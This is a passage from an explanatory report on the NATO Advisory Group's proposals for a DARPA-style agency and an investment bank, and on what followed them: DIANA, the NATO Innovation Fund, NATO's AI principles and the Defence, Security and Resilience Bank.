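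The missing legal design matters most for NATPA, because much of DARPA's success comes from how it makes decisions. Its programme managers stay for only three to five years, so they have reason to hurry. They can choose whether to have other scientists review a proposal, and if DARPA's leadership agrees, they can quickly end a project that misses its milestones. The Congressional Research Service lists some of the failures that DARPA has survived, including research on telepathy and a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam.

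An alliance would find it hard to allow this freedom. If NATPA ended a Bulgarian project and kept a French one, Bulgaria's government might well object, and under NATO's rules one objection can hold up a decision. The Reflection Group had warned that single countries were blocking decisions more often, usually over disputes with states outside NATO. In *Can Europe really build its own defence research agency?* (Oman Observer, 2024), Lars Frølund and Fiona Murray wrote that European funders rely on slow peer review and never withdraw money from a failing project. Allies also start from very different positions. Soare found that the United States, France, Britain and the Netherlands already had national approaches to EDTs, while for most central and eastern European members military use of these technologies was a long-term prospect. The allies with the most knowledge were not always willing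 to share it with the others.

Money is another obstacle. Frølund and Fiona Murray put DARPA's budget at more than $4 billion a year, about as much as all of NATO's common budgets in 2024. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, argued that DARPA benefits from its connection to a US defence budget of about $600 billion, which most imitators lack. Although DARPA belongs to a department that can buy what its projects produce, the Congressional Research Service still lists the transfer of DARPA's technology to the armed forces as an issue for Congress to consider. NATPA would have had to persuade up to 30 separate ministries to buy what its projects produced.

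The attempt could still be worthwhile. Allies would need consensus to agree on a charter and a budget, but they could then leave individual projects to the managers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has copied the independence of DARPA's managers, according to Frølund and Fiona Murray, though with less than £1 billion over several years. They still thought the case for a European DARPA was strong. They were not neutral, since both had roles at the NATO Innovation Fund, but they were frank about how far earlier copies had fallen short. Willing Allies could also have gone ahead without the rest. The Reflection Group had recommended an easier way to form coalitions inside NATO, and Center for American Progress analysts Bergmann and Cicarelli did not expect every Ally to join their proposed bank.

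An agency run by several countries could also do some things better than a national one. Smaller Allies cannot afford a DARPA of their own, and a company with a useful product could approach one office instead of 30. Armed forces that test equipment together can find out early whether it works with each other's systems. A NATPA with €100 million a year would have had a tiny fraction of DARPA's budget, but it could have paid for three navies to test the same microphone, which a single ministry has little reason to do.

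## How was the report received, and what came of its proposals?

The early responses came from NATO, the defence press and organisations with a member in the group. When C4ISRNET interviewed van Weel on 4 March 2021, he called the proposed agency and bank "bold ideas". He said NATO would "definitely" take them into account but also had to consider its existing structures and the wishes of its 30 members. NATO decides by consensus, so this was a polite warning that neither idea was likely to be adopted unchanged.

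C4ISRNET's article was mainly about the new EDT strategy and mentioned only two of the report's proposals, the agency and the bank. It described NATPA as a body that NATO would assemble from its existing capabilities and centres of excellence. That would have made NATPA easier to agree on than an entirely new agency, but also less like DARPA. Lauren Speranza, an analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, told C4ISRNET that NATO now had to find money for its plans and give start-ups faster access. She was talking about the strategy, but the report also had recommendations on both points.

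Two organisations that employed members of the group announced the report without mentioning its two largest proposals, the agency and the bank. Swinscow-Hall, writing for Imperial College London, where Chana worked, put values first. DIGITALEUROPE stressed cooperation with industry, and said that clear innovation missions and performance indicators would help companies bring inventions from the laboratory into use. It also wanted NATO to coordinate with EU research programmes to avoid duplication, a reasonable concern when most Allies were EU members and would be paying for both. NATO's timeline also omits the agency and the bank, and sums up the report as four recommendations, on technology literacy, innovation centres, financing and partnerships.

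Independent analysts mentioned the report only briefly. EDAM's *Maintaining NATO's Collective Technological Edge* (2022), a background note from a Turkish think tank, called the group's recommendations "crucial" and singled out the network of centres. But it rated the Reflection Group's call for a North Atlantic DARPA as more important, and did not mention that the Advisory Group had made a similar proposal. The Council on Geostrategy's *Emerging disruptive technologies*, an undated primer from a British think tank, described the agency and the bank in two sentences before turning to deterrence. None of these responses examined what the two bodies would cost, who would control them or whether they would work.

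### From an agency and a bank to an accelerator and a fund

At their Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO's leaders agreed to launch DIANA, an accelerator for start-ups, and to establish the NATO Innovation Fund, which buys shares in them. The Council on Geostrategy wrote that the summit approved the group's recommendations for an agency and a bank, but NATO's timeline lists only DIANA and the fund.

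In its *Annual Report 2021*, delivered in April 2022, the Advisory Group wrote that it had "advocated the creation of a NATO-wide innovation accelerator network" and "a formal equity-taking investment vehicle". Both statements have some basis in the first report, which had asked for a network of innovation centres and a bank with a venture capital fund that would own shares and intellectual property. But the second report mentions neither NATPA nor the Investment Bank, so anyone who read it alone would think that NATO had followed the group's advice more closely than it had.

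| Request in the first report | Nearest later measure |
|---|---|
| NATPA, a research agency | DIANA (agreed in 2021) |
| Network of innovation centres | DIANA's accelerator sites and test centres |
| Investment Bank: grants | Grants from DIANA |
| Investment Bank: seed and venture capital | NATO Innovation Fund (agreed in 2021) |
| Public principles of responsible use | Six principles in NATO's AI strategy (2021) |
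| Training and education | Human Capital Innovation Policy (2021) |
| Faster contracts | Rapid Adoption Action Plan (2025) |
| Clear market signals | Public statement of Allied demand (2026) |

### DIANA

An accelerator takes in young companies for a limited period and helps them develop a product and find customers. DIANA runs competitions in which companies propose solutions to defence problems, and gives the winners grants, mentoring and access to test sites. DARPA often funds research at an earlier stage. In the invented example from Riga, DIANA could give the microphone company a grant and somewhere to test its product. NATPA would have paid the company, the Norwegian university and the Italian manufacturer to do the research together.

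Foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022. DIANA launched its first three challenges in June 2023 and chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants that November. The selection came nearly two and a half years after the Brussels summit, and many start-ups cannot survive that long without new money.

In March 2024, DIANA roughly doubled its network, to 23 accelerator sites and 182 test centres in 28 Allied countries. Of all the outcomes, this network is closest to what the group had requested. DIANA had opened its first regional office a year earlier at Imperial College London's innovation hub. There is no evidence that Chana, a researcher at the college, influenced the choice of site, but the college benefited from an organisation whose charter he had helped to shape.

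The group had tried to give DIANA some of DARPA's character. Its second report called for "a high degree of flexibility and autonomy", leaders with technical and business experience, and a willingness to take risks. It warned that without these, DIANA might simply repeat earlier programmes. The group also used "dual-use" in an unusual sense, to mean technology that serves NATO's tactical needs and also reduces insecurity around the world. One of its examples was equipment that improves naval combat and helps to stop human trafficking or illegal fishing. NATO still uses the term in its ordinary sense.

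Russia's war against Ukraine has since given DIANA a more immediate purpose. NATO (2026) announced that DIANA and Ukraine had signed a memorandum of understanding on 29 October 2026. *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes it as DIANA's first such agreement with a partner country. The memorandum provides for additional funding for joint projects, though the ministry gave no amount. The two sides also plan to hold joint competitions and test products in Ukraine. They plan to align their catalogues of drones, radars and electronic warfare systems so that buyers can compare test results and see how close each product is to use.

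A separate NATO-Ukraine programme, UNITE – Brave NATO, has up to €50 million for joint projects. Its first competition, in 2026, offered €10 million in contracts for air defence and counter-drone technology. The programme follows the sequence the group had in mind for NATPA, from a military problem to a call for proposals and then a contract, but it is for urgent battlefield needs rather than long-term research.

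### The NATO Innovation Fund

The NIF is separate from DIANA and can invest in companies that have never taken part in the accelerator. Allies choose whether to join. Seventeen signed up in October 2021 to develop the fund's framework, and 21 had joined by the time of the group's second report. The number reached 24 with Finland and Sweden, which joined after they entered NATO.

Canada became the 25th member of the NATO Innovation Fund on 21 November 2026, according to Canada's Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). It is the first member in North America, so the United States, which has by far the largest defence budget in NATO, remains outside. Canada's commitment takes the fund's total past €1.1 billion, according to Dina's *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (2026). Canada first announced that it intended to join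 in 2023, and said in April 2024 that it had set the money aside.

The participating Allies are limited partners, so they supply the money and a professional team chooses the investments. This avoids one of the main difficulties with NATPA, because a government whose national company fails to win support cannot use NATO's consensus rule to block an investment elsewhere. It also means the North Atlantic Council does not oversee the fund in the way the group had proposed for its bank. The Council and the fund do stay in contact, and the fund's leaders attended a Council meeting on defence innovation on 4 November 2026, according to NATO (2026).

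The fund is small for its market. *Banking DSR* (Murray, Schneider-Sikorsky and Latham, 2025), a paper for the NIF, puts venture investment in defence, security and resilience at $5.2 billion in 2024 alone, more than four times the total Allies have committed to the fund. The fund's money therefore matters most where other investors hesitate. The group had expected the NATO name to reassure such investors that someone had checked a company's technology and its other backers.

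It is too early to judge the NIF by its profits, since it appointed its investment team only in 2023. The group wanted the fund's success measured mainly by strategic results, and warned that the fund might come to favour quick returns or lose its focus on dual-use technology. NATO's published figures do not show whether either body has succeeded, because they count applicants, sites and participating states, but not the products that armed forces have bought as a result.

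### Did the report lead to DIANA and the fund?

In June 2020, when Stoltenberg set out his priorities for the alliance's future, NATO had at most the outline of a plan for both bodies. According to NATO's retrospective timeline, they began to take shape then, a month before he appointed the Advisory Group. If so, the report would deserve little credit for either idea. But in March 2021, van Weel still spoke of working out "in what form will NATO engage" with start-ups and universities.

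The group probably had more influence in private than through its published report. By its own account, it did "significant work" on DIANA's charter during 2021 and helped officials structure the fund. It also reported informal feedback that the speed and effect of its work with NATO were "without precedent". The group was not a neutral judge of its own work, but its claim to have helped with the details is credible because the Innovation Unit served as its secretariat.

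It is harder to credit the group with originating the two ideas. NATO staff had already considered a venture fund in 2019, and the Reflection Group had called for a DARPA-style body in November 2020. The plans also moved away from the report's proposals between March and June 2021, when the research agency became an accelerator and only the bank's venture arm survived, as a fund. At most, the report gave outside support to plans that officials were already making.

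### Principles, skills and faster buying

Defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021. It set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, roughly, that people can detect when a system behaves in unintended ways and can switch it off. These principles are much closer to the decisions a defence ministry makes than are the human rights and development goals in the group's report.

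A year later, ministers established a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members from governments, universities, companies and civil society. In February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could help a commander decide whether a system is ready for use, which the report had not addressed. In July 2024, Allied leaders endorsed a revised strategy that takes account of generative AI, including the language models missing from the group's first chapter.

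The report deserves little credit for the six principles, because in the week NATO published it, Van Weel told C4ISRNET that the coming AI strategy would include guidance on responsible use. The six principles also apply only to AI, while the group had asked for principles on new technology in general.

The report's influence on education is easier to trace, but the results are less visible. During 2021, the group advised on NATO's Human Capital Innovation Policy, which covers how the organisation recruits, trains and keeps people with technical skills. The group thought NATO had enough people with general awareness of new technology but too few with deep expertise. It wanted NATO to tolerate failure more readily, and suggested a second panel of outside experts to turn the policy into specific steps.

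The group also feared that the policy would remain "a theoretical white paper, which is much admired, but not yet actioned". The policy appears only once in NATO's timeline, in the entry for the group's second report, with no later measures listed under it. This is weak evidence that NATO dropped the policy, since a timeline about technology could easily omit changes to recruitment and training. But it does suggest that education had a lower priority than DIANA and the fund, which both appear repeatedly.

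NATO took longer to act on the group's 2021 requests for faster contracts and clearer market signals. In June 2025, Allied leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to bring new products into the armed forces within 24 months. The following summer, NATO published its first public statement of the capabilities that Allies collectively need and began a pilot catalogue of new products that are ready to buy. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Allies' 2025 pledge to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security are much more likely reasons for the change than the group's report.

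NATO needed such a plan four years after agreeing to create DIANA, which also suggests that finding promising start-ups had been easier than getting their technology adopted. When Canada joined the NIF, the fund's president, Ari Jónsson, said that the "next step" was to speed up the adoption of start-ups' technology and help them win contracts. The Riga company would still need a navy to place an order, whether its support came from DIANA and the NIF or from NATPA and the Investment Bank.

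### Why banks still avoid some defence start-ups

In its second report, the group advised the NIF to align itself with investment that follows environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. By January 2025, the fund was arguing in *Removing Barriers to Responsible Investment in Defence, Security, and Resilience* that investors should stop excluding defence companies on ESG or ethical grounds, because the industry protects Western values.

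That November, Fiona Murray and colleagues published a study of 75 of Europe's largest banks. They read the lists of activities that the banks refuse to finance, and interviewed senior bankers. Most banks excluded companies that make controversial weapons, such as chemical weapons and cluster munitions. Just over 9%, or about seven banks, went further and restricted conventional weapons, dual-use start-ups or the whole defence industry. Banks in eastern Europe had the fewest restrictions. Those in Germany, France and Britain had more, even though the governments of those three countries were calling for higher defence spending.

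If only about seven banks have such broad bans, other obstacles probably matter more. The bankers said defence contracts were too opaque for them to judge whether a borrower would be paid. Banks often repeated the same work in successive checks for reputational risk and financial crime, and some managers gave up on accounts that took too much time. Dual-use start-ups made matters worse by hiding their defence work for fear of rejection.

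This evidence comes from an investor that wants banks to lend to the companies it owns. Still, it suggests that the group's remedy for reputational risk, a set of published principles, would solve only part of the problem. Principles can reassure a bank that worries about its image, but they do not help it understand a company's contracts or make a loan more likely to be repaid.

### The Defence, Security and Resilience Bank

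A new multilateral lender, the Defence, Security and Resilience Bank (DSRB), is meant to deal with that financial risk. Nine countries signed its founding charter in Luxembourg on 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *9 countries sign agreement to launch defense bank* (2026) lists them as Albania, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine. The bank will have its headquarters in Canada and is expected to open in 2027, once its members have ratified the agreement.

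The DSRB will help governments borrow cheaply and will share the risk when commercial banks lend to defence companies, particularly small suppliers. Suppose a Romanian maker of drone motors wants to borrow €10 million to double its output. Its bank hesitates because the company has no credit rating and the defence ministry is slow to sign contracts. If the DSRB guaranteed half the loan, the bank could lose at most €5 million of what it lent, so it might agree to lend, or charge less interest.

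The DSRB grew out of the plan for a NATO bank that predates the Advisory Group, and does not carry out the group's own proposal. The group wanted a NATO bank that would give grants to innovators and buy shares in young companies, whereas the DSRB is outside NATO, includes Ukraine as a member and will mainly finance procurement and production. Rob Murray, who proposed the DSRB, now runs the non-profit company that is helping to set it up, according to Business Wire.

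The bank's main weakness is its membership. When the nine countries announced their plan at NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026, Spicer, Withers and Jones of Reuters noted that Canada was the only one in the G7 group of large economies, which could limit the bank's resources. The Atlantic Council had suggested that the United States, Japan and ten northern European countries might form the core, but only Latvia of those twelve has signed. The bank aims for a AAA credit rating, the highest available, but Canada and Luxembourg are the only founders on the Atlantic Council's list of NATO members with that rating.

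The DSRB is also short of money. Its €100 billion in authorised capital is the most its members may subscribe, not money it already holds. *Nine countries, including Ukraine, Canada, and Latvia, establish an international defense bank* (Meduza, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that organisers had raised just over €4 billion by late November, against a target of €20 billion for that stage. More countries may still join. Lithuania has said it will once it completes its internal procedures, and *Global defense bank launched as other nations given extra time to join* (Withers, Jones and Papadimas, 2026) reported that others have more time to decide.

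RUSI's *Allies Should Unite on Defence Finance* (2026) raises a different objection, that the DSRB would make borrowing cheaper without giving governments a financial reason to buy equipment together. Each might spend the money on its own national systems and further fragment Europe's defence market. The bank's supporters reply that joint procurement is often slow and of doubtful value. Britain, the Netherlands, Finland and Poland have proposed a rival, the Multilateral Defence Mechanism, which would lend for joint purchases and hold shared stockpiles. RUSI considers the two compatible, but warns that they might compete for the same governments' money and both end up too small. It thinks supporting commercial loans to suppliers could be the DSRB's most important contribution, and that this might justify doing without an incentive for joint procurement. But the bank's capital limits how many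 investments it can guarantee, and RUSI thinks the bank would benefit from the backing of at least one large European economy.
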